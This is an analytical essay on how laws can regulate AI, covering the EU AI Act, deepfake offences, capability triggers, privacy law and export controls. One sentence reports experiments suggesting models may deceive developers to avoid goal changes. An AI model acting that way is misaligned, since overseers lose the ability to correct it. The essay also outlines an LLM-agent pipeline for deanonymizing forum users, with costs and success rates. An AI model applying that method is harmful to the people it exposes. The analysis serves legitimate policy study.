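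Legislators could let anyone give advice, punish false claims to hold a licence, and require licences only for acts such as prescribing dangerous drugs or representing someone else in court. Licences would then serve less to certify knowledge, which AI can increasingly supply, and more to ensure that an identifiable person or firm is accountable for the result.

Some of the remaining harm calls for rules that apply to everyone, licensed or not. US federal courts can penalise anyone who signs a filing without making reasonable checks, including people who represent themselves. That rule applies to Dela Torre's invented citation whether or not ChatGPT practised law.

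Licensing is also poorly suited to preventing deliberate crime, because it works on people who want to practise openly and have a livelihood to lose. People planning a crime, such as hacking a hospital to extort it, will not apply for a licence.

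## Writing a rule about an activity or a capability

To cover criminals who fall outside licensing laws and revenue thresholds, a law has to describe what they do or what their tools can do, so its wording matters a great deal. Legislators have defined some narrow acts fairly well, such as publishing fake nude pictures of real people. They have had more trouble defining broad categories of AI use, and general skills such as hacking are even harder to define.

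### Europe's list of high-risk uses

Besides its rules for large models, the EU's AI Act lists uses of AI that it treats as high-risk. These uses include choosing job applicants, marking exams, judging whether someone can repay a loan and helping the police evaluate evidence. The company that puts such a system on the market is its "provider" and has most of the duties, such as testing and documentation.

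A business or public body that uses the system in its work is a "deployer". It must follow the provider's instructions, have competent people oversee the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months and tell people when the system helps make decisions about them.

These duties depend on how AI is used, so the twelve-person Firm C has them if it uses AI to sort job applicants. Firm C can also become a provider by turning a general-purpose model into a high-risk product. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, the original provider must then help Firm C with documents and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

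Person D has no such duties at home, because the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional activity. EU data protection law has a similar household exemption. A café owner who uses AI to rank job applicants is a deployer, but a parent who uses the same tool to choose a babysitter probably is not. The exclusion depends on why someone uses the system, so a freelancer at work is a deployer too.

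The duties for high-risk uses were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, a law firm's summary of the amendments, gives the new date as 2 December 2027. For AI that serves as a safety component in products such as toys and medical devices, the duties begin in August 2028. They were delayed mainly because the technical standards were not ready, and companies would have had no agreed way to show that they had met their legal duties.

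The amendments also weakened a duty on all providers and deployers to ensure that their staff understood AI. Providers and deployers now only have to take measures to support that understanding, because the original duty was a particular burden on smaller companies. A law that starts from uses may therefore still need to consider the size of the user.

### A Texas bill with a very wide "decision"

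Texas legislators had similar difficulties with House Bill 1709, the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*. As introduced, the bill defined a "consequential decision" as any decision with a material, legal or similarly significant effect on a consumer's access to, or the cost or terms of, things such as jobs, housing and insurance. It classed an AI system as high-risk if the system was a "substantial factor" in such a decision.

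Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that this would have covered many small steps before a final decision. For example, when a business advertises a job on social media, an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement, which affects who applies. The business might therefore have had to write an impact assessment for its use of social media.

This objection only partly fits the bill's text. The business in the example is small, and the bill exempted small businesses. To be a "substantial factor", AI also had to outweigh every other factor, and an advertising algorithm rarely matters more than the interview when a company chooses whom to hire. The objection fits an earlier draft better, the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*, in which AI only had to be "a contributing factor".

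But the definition didn't explain where one decision ended and the next began, so a court could have treated showing the advertisement as a separate decision. The algorithm would then have been by far the most important factor, and the bill would have covered any large employer that advertised this way.

The bill's definition of "consumer" may also have been too narrow, because it excluded anyone acting in an employment context. A court might have concluded that the exclusion covered job applicants, in which case the rules on hiring would have protected nobody.

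The bill required deployers to assess each high-risk system, or group of comparable systems, every year and to tell consumers that they were dealing with AI, even when this was obvious. If 10,000 businesses each had to write two assessments a year at $4,000 per assessment, the total cost would be $80 million a year. If ten frontier developers each spent $5 million a year complying with a law on large firms, the total would be $50 million. The rule on uses would cost more overall, although each business would pay only $8,000.

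In June 2025 Texas enacted a narrower law, House Bill 149. It dropped most of this paperwork and instead banned developing or deploying AI with the intent to cause particular harms, such as unlawful discrimination. The EU kept its assessments but exempted systems that only perform a narrow procedural task. Providers that rely on this exemption must still register the system.

### Publishing an intimate image

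A criminal offence needs no such paperwork. The U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or fake. For a fake image of an adult, prosecutors must prove all of the following:

- The defendant knowingly published the image through an online service.
- The image shows an identifiable person, and a reasonable person could not tell it from a real picture.
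- The person shown did not consent to its publication.
- The person had not voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting.
- What it shows is not a matter of public concern.
- The defendant intended to cause harm, or the publication did cause harm.

The maximum penalty is two years in prison. If the image shows a child, the maximum is three years, and prosecutors must prove an intention to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child or to arouse sexual desire. Threatening to publish a fake image can bring 18 months, or 30 months if it shows a child. Exceptions cover purposes such as medicine, police work and reporting a crime.

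Even this fairly precise law has gaps. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) notes that the law does not define "publish", so a court might decide that sending an image to one person does not count as publishing. A defendant could also argue that a prominent "AI-generated" label makes a fake distinguishable from a real picture, even though the label hardly reduces the humiliation.

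The Act's rules for platforms may contain a drafting mistake. Its criminal provisions refer separately to "intimate visual depictions" and "digital forgeries", but the duty to remove images mentions only "intimate visual depictions". A court could therefore conclude that platforms do not have to remove deepfakes. The Congressional Research Service adds that the definitions also support the opposite reading, because the Act describes a digital forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction.

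The first person convicted under the Act was James Strahler of Ohio, who had more than 24 AI platforms and 100 web-based models on his phone, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Columbus man pleads guilty*. Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026) reports that he used them to make more than 700 images for a website dedicated to child sexual abuse material.

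A court sentenced Strahler to 15 years in prison (404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*). That is far above the maximum under the Take It Down Act, so most of the sentence must rest on the other charges, cyberstalking and producing obscene images of child abuse. The case shows that prosecutors can use the new offence, but not that its penalties alone would deter someone like Strahler.

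Prosecutors had brought a further series of cases by July 2026, according to Raw Story's *Red flags fly over Melania's 'signature tool' for Trump DOJ* (2026). The Justice Department has also seized websites that published fake nudes of famous women, as TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026) reports.

### From the image to the tool

The TAKE IT DOWN Act does not forbid Person D from making a fake nude of a neighbour and keeping it. Other countries have gone further. *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill* (Bailie, 2026) compares their laws on sexual deepfakes of adults for the Northern Ireland Assembly.

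| Place | Act | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| **United States** | Publishing the image | 2 years in prison |
| **Australia (federal law)** | Transmitting it | 6 years, or 7 if the offender also made or altered it |
| **England and Wales** | Making or requesting it | A magistrates' court sentence, since no higher court can try the offence |
| **South Korea** | Making it | 7 years |
| **South Korea** | Possessing, buying, saving or watching it | 3 years |

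The offence in England and Wales does not require proof of motive. It is enough that the defendant intentionally made or requested the image without the person's consent and without reasonably believing that the person had consented.

Legislators can also prohibit the tool. In February 2025 the UK government proposed making it a crime to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply an AI tool for generating child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The offence would cover only tools "made or adapted" for that purpose, so having an ordinary image model that someone else might misuse would not be a crime. In December 2025 the government said it would also ban tools designed to make fake nudes.

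The EU's July amendments banned both kinds of tool from 2 December 2026. A provider breaks the ban if its system's intended purpose is to make such images. A provider also breaks the ban if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from the system without significant technical changes, and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate precautions. The AI Act's fines for prohibited practices go up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

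This rule is partly capability-based because it can apply before anyone has misused the system. But it does not require providers to remove the capability altogether. A general-purpose image model may stay on the market if its safeguards are good enough.

The ban on using these tools covers deployers who use a system for the purpose of making such images, and the amendments did not change the definition of a deployer. The ban therefore does not seem to apply if Person D makes a fake nude at home for private reasons. Whether doing so is a crime depends on the member state's criminal law.

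### Why hacking is harder to define

A court can often decide whether a fake nude is illegal by looking at the picture and asking the person shown whether they consented. Such images also have almost no legitimate uses, so a rule against them needs only a short list of exceptions.

Code that attacks a computer looks the same whether or not the computer's owner gave permission. A law can define "breaking into a computer without permission" quite easily, but a definition of "code that can break into computers" would also cover the work of security researchers. Curl and Rozenshtein similarly compare AI models to an electric motor, whose safety depends on what people use it for.

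Britain's Computer Misuse Act makes it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, to make a hacking tool intending that someone will use it for an attack, or to supply one believing that this is likely. This test of intention or belief works reasonably well for a person who sells a program to criminals. It fits AI developers badly, because a developer that releases a model to millions of people can be almost certain that somebody will misuse it, even if nearly everyone uses it lawfully.

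### Rules triggered by what a model can do

Legislators may still want to act before a dangerous skill causes harm. In *Adaptive AI Laws*, Skladany suggests passing laws now with duties that begin, or become stricter, as models become more capable. Developers would know what to expect, and legislators would not have to predict when a particular skill will arrive.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have voluntarily promised to apply certain safeguards to any model with a certain capability. Skladany considers the promises inadequate because they do not bind every developer, carry no penalties and let private companies decide what is sufficient.

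A statute would have to replace the company's judgment with a test. Suppose a duty applies to any model that solves at least 50 of 100 hacking tasks. The score depends on how long the model may work on each task, what software it can use and how hard the testers try to get good results. If the law lets developers decide these things, they can choose conditions that produce a low score.

Chance also affects the score. A model that solves 52 percent of such tasks on average has about a 31 percent chance of solving fewer than 50 in a fresh set of 100. If its developer could run the test three times and report only the lowest score, the chance of avoiding the duty would rise to about 67 percent.

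Some skills take a long time to measure. One of Skladany's examples is a safeguard for any model that can guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. Testing for this ability would require studying novices. The eight-week laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues was too small to give a clear answer, and developers may replace a model before a larger trial could finish.

Capability triggers are particularly hard to apply during training. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that dangerous properties are likely to emerge at this stage, when they are hardest to identify. Experts also disagree about which properties are dangerous. For example, some experiments suggest that models may deceive their developers to avoid having their goals changed, but experts dispute whether this predicts how models behave outside the laboratory.

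### The incentive not to test

Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that developers would have an incentive not to test their models, and that incentive could be strong. Suppose a law applies only to models with a known dangerous capability. A test costs $1 million, the developer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its model is above the legal threshold, and the resulting duties would cost $20 million. Testing then has an expected cost of $7 million, while not testing costs nothing.

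Legislators could reverse this incentive by presuming that an untested model is above the line. Not testing would then cost $20 million, so the developer would save $13 million on average by testing. But legislators could not sensibly presume this about every model, because even a student's homework project would count as dangerous until somebody tested it. They would need an initial criterion for who must test, such as spending or the compute threshold that Heim and Koessler recommend.

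The test results would then determine which precautions the developer had to take. An outside body could run the tests, so that the developer could not choose the conditions or report only its best result.

Testers may also need legal protection, because someone who checks whether a model can produce child abuse images may commit a crime if it does. The EU's amendments let national law protect legitimate testing of this kind. In November 2025 the UK government proposed allowing authorised organisations to carry out such tests.

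### Possession and private use

A ban on possessing a model affects what people keep on their own computers, while a ban on publishing images applies only when they do something to others. The authorities may have to search people's computers to enforce a possession ban. Such a ban can also make people offenders even though they have not changed their behaviour. If 100,000 people had lawfully downloaded a model before a legislature banned it, they would all have to delete it, even if only a hundred would ever have misused it.

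Legislators can reduce this burden by banning only tools that have little lawful use, as the UK proposal on child abuse images did. They could also punish possession only when the possessor intends to commit a crime. That would protect most people who have a general-purpose model, but the authorities could rarely act until they had evidence of a plan.

Skladany would restrict who may use certain models, starting with non-experts who want specialised models for medical research. Skladany recognises that limiting information is unusual in a democracy but compares such limits to the screening of people who work with dangerous viruses. The comparison is reasonable for a model that stays on a supplier's machines. It is weaker for a model that people can download, because nobody can recall every copy the way a laboratory can lock up a virus.

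The US Constitution limits bans on private possession. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state could not punish someone merely for having obscene material at home. It later allowed bans on possessing abuse images of real children. In February 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin relied on *Stanley* to dismiss a charge of possessing obscene AI-generated images of children, but let charges of producing and distributing such images proceed. The government appealed the dismissal. A US ban on viewing fake sexual images of adults, like South Korea's, could face a similar challenge.

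Free-speech law may also limit control of the models themselves. Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that the US First Amendment probably covers the algorithms behind AI models but not their weights. They base their argument partly on court rulings about encryption code. They also expect the amendment to protect what people write with a model's help.

Mark and Scher think the government could require approval before a developer releases a model, provided the approval process had proper procedures. Banning the publication of AI research would be much harder to justify, because the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Their view on model weights is plausible but uncertain, because the law on whether software counts as speech is unsettled.

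xAI's attempt to block a Minnesota law may clarify how far a state can go in banning AI tools. In May 2026 the state's legislators voted by 197 to one to ban AI "nudification" (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026). State officials can fine companies that enable people to make fake nudes (MPR News, *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection*, 2026).

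Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued a few days before the ban took effect. According to CBS News, it called the law an "overbroad, content-based ban on free speech". Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, condemns nudification apps but agrees that the law is far too broad.

In September a federal judge refused to suspend the law during the lawsuit, reasoning that xAI would have acted sooner if it had feared irreparable harm. *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) notes that xAI had already changed Grok in Minnesota by then, and that the ruling did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment.

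## Deciding what private individuals must do: privacy law

People can do harm with information without committing a crime, for example by working out who writes an anonymous blog or by recording strangers on a train. Legislators therefore have to decide whether privacy duties designed for organisations should also bind people acting for themselves. US privacy laws mostly cover particular kinds of business and leave individuals out, so Person D is almost free to identify strangers with AI. European Union law covers nearly everyone, with an exemption for private life, and gives very many people legal duties that the authorities hardly ever enforce.

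### Classes of business in the United States

US privacy law consists largely of separate laws for particular kinds of actor. The Fair Credit Reporting Act puts its main duties on credit bureaus and similar companies that sell reports about people. The privacy rules under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, bind health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, and companies that handle data for them. A neighbour who reveals a patient's diagnosis does not break these rules, even in cases where a hospital would.

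The California Consumer Privacy Act is more general, but it still covers only businesses that operate for profit and meet at least one of three tests:

- The business had more than $26.625 million in revenue in the previous year. According to Orrick's *California Privacy Protection Agency increases fines and penalties for 2025* (2024), the figure was $25 million until the state adjusted it for inflation. The next adjustment is due in January 2027.
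- It buys, sells or shares the personal information of at least 100,000 Californian consumers or households a year.
- It earns at least half of its revenue from selling or sharing personal information, a test that Usercentrics, a seller of privacy software, lists alongside the other two.

Firm C, the twelve-person company, is well below the revenue threshold. The second test would cover it if it sold data on the faces of 150,000 Californians, but it would probably have no duties under the Act if it only collected the pictures for its own use. Person D is not a business, so none of the tests applies.

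Some laws are exceptions to this pattern. Illinois requires a "private entity" to get written consent before collecting a scan of someone's face, and it defines that term to include individuals. The federal rule on transferring bulk personal data to countries such as China also depends on the data rather than the type of business.

### Everyone except at home in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, binds any "controller", meaning a person or organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. A controller needs a legal basis for using the data, such as consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs the interests of the people concerned. It must also tell those people how it uses their data, give them a copy if they ask and keep it secure.

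EU privacy law has a household exemption for an individual's "purely personal or household activity." The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), set the exemption's limits in two cases under an earlier law with almost the same wording.

The first concerned Bodil Lindqvist, a church volunteer in Sweden who made web pages at home in 1998 for people preparing for confirmation. The pages described 18 colleagues in a mildly humorous way, gave some telephone numbers and hobbies, and mentioned that one colleague had injured her foot and was working half-time. Lindqvist had not asked the colleagues, but she removed the pages when she learned that some objected. A Swedish court still fined her 4,000 kronor, about €450 according to the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-101/01* (2003).

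In *Bodil Lindqvist* (2003), the CJEU held that the exemption covers only activities that are part of private or family life. Publishing information on the internet to an indefinite number of people does not qualify, even if the publisher is a volunteer with no commercial purpose. The European Commission had warned that exempting all non-commercial pages would also exempt pages meant to disparage people.

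After repeated attacks on his family's home in the Czech Republic, František Ryneš put a fixed camera under the eaves. It recorded his entrance, the public footpath and the entrance to the house opposite. He published none of the footage, and the camera continually erased old recordings. When someone broke a window with a catapult, the recording helped the police identify two suspects. One of them complained to the data protection office, which fined Ryneš for filming people without telling them or getting their consent.

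In *František Ryneš v Úřad pro ochranu osobních údajů* (2014), the CJEU reasoned that exceptions to a fundamental right must be narrow, and that the law exempts only a "purely" personal activity. A camera that covers even part of a public space points outwards from the owner's private setting, so the exemption does not apply, even if the owner's motive is to protect their family.

But Ryneš could still argue that his filming was lawful. The CJEU noted that his interest in protecting his family and property might justify recording without consent, and that the law allowed exceptions to the duty to inform people. The exemption determines only whether data protection law requires someone to justify what they do.

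### Many people regulated, few pursued

The two judgments bring a lot of ordinary behaviour under the GDPR. Someone who posts about a colleague on a public page resembles Lindqvist, and someone whose doorbell camera films the pavement resembles Ryneš. Both have duties designed for organisations with staff. *Realising the Right to Data Portability for the Domestic Internet of Things* (2018) asks how a homeowner should respond if neighbours caught on camera at a barbecue request their data in a portable format.

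The law firm CMS's database of GDPR fines contains 385 fines against individuals and private associations, worth €4.29 million in total, according to *GDPR Enforcement in Individuals & Private Associations* (CMS, 2026). The median was €1,000, and most fines against private individuals were below €2,000. Two Spanish football associations account for €1.6 million of the total. Fines against individuals and private associations make up less than 0.1 percent of the value of all fines in the database, which was about €6.11 billion by March 2026, according to *Numbers and Figures* (CMS, 2026).

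Spain imposed 60 percent of the fines in this category, and nearly half of them were for video surveillance. A person's chance of being fined therefore depends heavily on where they live and whether a neighbour complains. CMS found that authorities also consider the person's motives, how many people they affected and whether they could have foreseen the violation.

The true number of fines is higher because some authorities do not publish them. The database grew by 440 fines in its latest year, while EU authorities imposed 2,161 in 2025, according to GRC Report's *GDPR Enforcement Tops €1.1 Billion in 2025*. If the database misses the same share of fines against individuals and associations as it does of fines overall, authorities would have imposed around 1,900 on them in nearly eight years, or about 240 a year among some 450 million people. Small fines may go unpublished more often, but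 the risk of being fined would be tiny even if there were ten times as many. If one violator in a thousand paid the median fine, the expected cost of a violation would be €1.

Low enforcement was tolerable when one person could do little with other people's data. A neighbour's camera might record a stranger's face, but the neighbour would rarely find out whose face it was.

### Naming an anonymous writer for a few dollars

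*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could identify people from what they write online. The researchers started with 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to a LinkedIn profile, so they already knew who the users were. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. An agent then searched the web and tried to identify the user.

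The agent identified 226 of the 338 users, or 67 percent. It named the wrong person in 25 cases and almost always gave no answer in the rest. About 90 percent of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, while a human investigator might need hours for the same work. Lermen and colleagues conclude that AI mainly lowers the cost of finding clues that a skilled person could already find.

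The researchers also tried the agent on interviews with scientists, which Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. Of 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, the agent named 11, and the researchers judged nine of the names correct. They could not fully verify these matches, but this test was closer to a real attack because Anthropic had already tried to protect the scientists' identities.

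A larger test worked in the opposite direction, from 987 known LinkedIn profiles to about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. It had four steps:

1. A language model extracted revealing details from each account, such as jobs and interests.
2. A search program picked the 100 accounts most similar to each LinkedIn profile.
3. Language models compared these candidates and chose the best match, if there was one.
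4. The system discarded matches in which it had too little confidence.

With the confidence level set so that 99 percent of its answers were right, the system found 45.1 percent of the people. Without the third step it found 4.4 percent, and an older method that compared lists of attributes found 0.1 percent.

These rates probably exaggerate the danger to careful writers. Anyone who links a forum account to LinkedIn is not trying to hide, and Lermen and colleagues say such profiles are easier to identify than most pseudonymous ones. People who write more are also easier to identify. In a test that matched people's comments about films across Reddit communities, the system found 3.1 percent of those who had mentioned one film in both places, but 48.1 percent of those who had mentioned ten or more. In this test, 90 percent of its answers were right.

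Even a fairly accurate tool can hurt people it misidentifies. If someone used the first agent on 1,000 accounts and it succeeded at the same rate, they would pay at most $4,000, identify about 670 people and attribute about 74 accounts to the wrong person. A stalker or an angry employer might act on all of these names without knowing which were wrong.

Person D would not meet California's thresholds. Even a business that bought data on all 89,000 accounts in the larger test would stay below the 100,000 threshold. Under the GDPR, publishing a writer's name would make Person D a controller, as in *Lindqvist*. If Person D tells nobody, it is less clear whether the GDPR applies. Its preamble mentions online activity as a possible private use, but investigating a stranger is directed outwards, much like Ryneš's camera.

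A pending EU proposal could make the reach of privacy law depend on the tools a person has. As ICLE, a research centre on law and economics, describes it, information would not count as personal data for someone who could not identify the person it concerns by means they were reasonably likely to use. This would narrow the law, but perhaps by less than its drafters expect. If an AI agent can identify an anonymous writer for $4, the writer's posts may be personal data for anyone who subscribes to it.

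### Faces on the street

It is easier to identify a person from a face than from a writing style. In 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, connected Meta's camera glasses to a public face search engine and a language model that extracted names from the results. They could identify strangers within seconds, according to The Omniview (2026). This was a demonstration rather than a controlled test, so it gives no reliable error rate, but the students used products that anyone could buy.

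Manufacturers could build the same ability into the glasses. In June 2026, WIRED found code for an unreleased face-recognition feature called NameTag in Meta's companion app (Horne, 2026, *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize*). Meta said it was still exploring the technology. A day later it removed the code from the app, which was then on 50 million phones (Constantin, 2026, *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*).

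PPC Land's *Hamburg regulator finds Ray-Ban Meta glasses expose bystanders without consent* (2026) summarises a September report on the glasses by Hamburg's data protection authority. The authority found no active face recognition, but it found that the recording light was practically invisible outdoors. It compared someone wearing the glasses on public transport to the operator of a body camera, and concluded that the household exemption often does not apply and that the wearer is a controller.

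The wearer then needs a legal basis. Bystanders cannot consent to something they do not notice, and the authority thought their interests would usually outweigh the wearer's unless the wearer made the recording obvious. It thought there might be an exception for visually impaired people who use the glasses to get around. If the wearer lets Meta train AI on the recordings, the authority considers the two jointly responsible. If face recognition is switched on, both would also be subject to the GDPR's stricter rules on biometric data, which normally require explicit consent or another narrow exception.

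Hamburg's reading is disputed. The law firm Noerr argues in *Private video recordings made using wearables in public spaces* that *Ryneš* concerned a fixed camera continuously recording one place, and that the exemption should depend on a recording's purpose and how much it intrudes. According to Noerr, Sweden's regulator treats the glasses much like mobile phones and considers the GDPR relevant when people share recordings widely. Noerr is right that a holiday video serves the same purpose whichever device records it. But people can usually see a raised phone, and a purpose test is hard to apply when the wearer can decide months later to identify everyone in the video.

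In practice, regulators rely heavily on people who wear smart glasses to be considerate. *A view from Brussels*, a column from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, notes that Norway's and France's authorities have largely asked wearers to tell people when they are recording and to avoid intimate situations. The German organisation HateAid has targeted the sellers instead. Its *Big Brother is watching* (2026) announced a criminal complaint against Meta, Ray-Ban, Oakley and several retailers, arguing that selling the glasses in Germany is itself an offence.

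### An agent that remembers everyone

A personal agent can collect data without a specific request from its owner. Suppose Person D's agent listens to conversations, looks up everyone Person D meets, and keeps notes on their jobs, children and health. The notes are partly an address book, which the CJEU regards as purely personal even if it incidentally concerns other people's private lives, but they are also files on people who may not know about them.

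IAPP's *Data subjects as controllers* notes that people who use chatbots can be controllers of what they type and what the chatbot returns, but that the household exemption would cover many such uses. The exemption seems right for notes about friends. The case for it is weaker if the agent searches for a stranger's medical history after a two-minute chat, and it does not apply if Person D uses the notes to find customers. In every case, the company that runs the agent keeps its own GDPR duties, because the exemption covers only individuals.

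The table applies both designs to these examples. The American column leaves aside general laws such as those on stalking.

| Use of AI | US privacy laws | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| **Person D identifies a writer and tells nobody** | No duties | Disputed |
| **Person D publishes the writer's name** | No duties | Person D needs a legal basis and must normally inform the writer |
| **Person D identifies strangers through glasses** | No duties in most states; written consent in Illinois | In Hamburg's view, usually requires each stranger's explicit consent |
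| **Person D's agent keeps notes on friends** | No duties for Person D; the supplier may have some | Person D is exempt; the supplier has duties |
| **Person D uses the notes to find customers** | No duties unless the business meets a California test | Person D and the supplier both have duties |
| **Firm C sells a service that identifies faces** | Depends on California's tests and state biometric laws | Firm C has the full set of duties |

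### Keeping the exemption narrow

One response to the new tools is to read the exemption as narrowly as Hamburg does, so that the GDPR still applies to Person D. *On the Principle of Accountability* (2020) explains that courts lean this way because the exemption is all or nothing. If it applies, the GDPR gives the person being filmed no protection against the camera's owner.

The objection is that the alternative is also all or nothing. Van Alsenoy (2016) points out in *I tweet therefore I am subject to data protection law* that data protection law is highly procedural and that complying takes expertise and resources that usually only organisations have. Most people outside the exemption will therefore break some rule without knowing it. The CJEU recognised this problem in *Lindqvist* and told national courts to keep penalties proportionate because the law's scope was so wide and its duties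 so many. This protects people from ruinous fines but leaves them without guidance on how to comply.

### Grading duties by effect

Legislators could instead make the duties depend on what the person does to others. A group of EU regulators once proposed judging whether the exemption applied by how public the activity was, its scale and frequency, and its adverse effects. Van Alsenoy thought the proposal made sense for social media. More recently, the European Law Institute's *Simpler, fairer, more effective* suggested lists of prohibited and exempt uses of data, and light rules for "small-scale controllers" whose uses are not high-risk.

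Critics worry about both the lighter duties and how legislators would allocate them. The digital rights network EDRi (2025) opposed an EU plan to free more organisations from keeping records of how they use data, arguing that organisations need those records to find and contain breaches. IAPP's *Reforming the GDPR for tomorrow's technologies* objects that an organisation's size may not reflect the risk of what it does with data. EDRi's objection matters little for Person D, who was never likely to keep such records. IAPP's is serious, because exposing one anonymous critic of a violent gang involves only a single record but could get someone killed.

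A graded law should therefore give more weight to the act and its likely effect than to the number of records. For private individuals, legislators could replace most of the GDPR's procedures with a few prohibitions, such as bans on identifying strangers by their faces without consent or on exposing an anonymous person to danger. Person D could understand such rules without a lawyer. The rules would need exceptions, since a journalist may have good reason to reveal who runs an anonymous account, and a blind person may want to know who has entered the room. The rules alone also would not raise the low chance of getting caught.

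### Leaving it to the victim

The remaining option is to exempt individuals broadly and let the people they harm sue. In England, people can sue for harassment and for misuse of private information, and many European countries let people object to the use of their image. IAPP's column from Brussels suggests that this image right might protect people filmed with smart glasses. Such claims place no burden on people who harm nobody, and a judge can consider the whole context.

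They can also work alongside data protection law. In 2021 an English county court found that a man whose doorbell and other cameras recorded a neighbour had harassed her and broken data protection rules. She knew who he was and could see the cameras.

An anonymous writer is in a weaker position. In 2009 the English High Court refused to stop The Times from naming a police officer who wrote a blog under a pseudonym, because it considered blogging a public activity. The court did not know then that a reporter had broken into the officer's email account. Harassment law has a different gap. In England a claim requires a course of conduct, normally on at least two occasions, so publishing a name once would not normally qualify, even though it may be enough to ruin someone's life.

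Suing also takes money, and Person D may be unable to pay damages. The victim must first find out what happened. An agent can identify a writer from public posts without contacting the writer or breaking into anything, so a person who loses a job over an anonymous blog may never learn who linked them to it.

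## Following the item instead of the actor: export control

Export control law depends mostly on what someone sends abroad. If a chip or computer file needs a licence to leave the United States, both Lab A and Person D need one to send it. Prosecutors have used these rules against very small firms as well as large ones. But the US government lost control of encryption software once people published it, and open-weight models pose the same problem.

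### How the licence decision works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations. These cover goods, software and "technology", which means information needed to develop, produce or use something, such as a blueprint. An exporter has to answer four questions.

1. **What is the item?** BIS keeps a control list that describes items by their technical characteristics.
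2. **Where is it going?** A listed item may need a licence for China but not for Canada.
3. **Who will receive it?** Some recipients need a licence for almost everything.
4. **What will they use it for?** Even an unlisted item needs a licence if the sender knows that it will help build a missile or a biological weapon in certain countries.

Suppose Person D wants to send an advanced Nvidia AI chip to a friend in Shenzhen. The chip is on the list and China is a restricted destination, so Person D needs a licence, even if the friend is a harmless hobbyist. Person D would not normally need a licence to send the same friend a keyboard.

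Since October 2023, the main test for AI chips has multiplied a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. A score of 4,800 or more puts a chip under the strictest controls. Nvidia's A100 performs about 624 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores 624 × 8 = 4,992. The rule is activity-based, because it applies to anyone who exports, and capability-based, because performance decides which chips it covers. According to a Justice Department court filing, wilful violations are a crime, and an individual can go to prison for up to 20 years.

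An export can also happen without anything crossing a border. If an engineer in Texas gives controlled technology or source code to a foreign colleague in the next room, the law treats this as an export to the colleague's home country. Lawyers call it a "deemed export". The rule does not apply to colleagues who are permanent US residents. It also leaves out object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

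BIS adds lists of actors to these item rules. The best known is the Entity List, which names foreign companies, research institutes and some individuals. Exporters need a licence to send them almost anything the regulations cover, including goods that anyone else in the same country could buy freely.

Actor lists don't cover new firms until regulators add them. The US put the Chinese computer maker Sugon on the Entity List in 2019. The New York Times reported in 2024 that, within about six months of the listing, former Sugon executives had founded a new company, Nettrix, which became one of China's largest makers of AI servers. BIS did not list Nettrix until March 2025. The chip rules at least applied to Nettrix from the day they took effect, because they cover all buyers in China.

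### Encryption passes to individuals

In the early 1990s the US government treated strong encryption software as a munition, and nobody could export it without the State Department's permission. Armies, spies and banks had been the main users of strong encryption. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer, released PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a free program that let anyone with a home computer encrypt their messages. Other people posted it online, and copies soon spread abroad.

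Federal prosecutors began investigating Zimmermann in 1993 for possibly exporting PGP illegally, but dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. A law that applied only to arms manufacturers would not have covered him. The rule covering the item gave prosecutors a reason to investigate him, but PGP was already abroad by then, and a conviction would not have brought the copies back.

The rule also treated printed code differently from the same code on a disk, which was hard to defend. In 1994 the State Department told the engineer Phil Karn that he could export a textbook containing encryption code without a licence, but not a disk with the same code. The following year, MIT Press published the source code of the encryption program PGP as a book. Volunteers in Europe later scanned a printed copy of a newer version and rebuilt the program from it.

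Meanwhile Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method called Snuffle. The State Department refused permission for both the code and the academic paper that described it, so Bernstein sued. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) examines the case as a leading precedent on whether computer code is speech.

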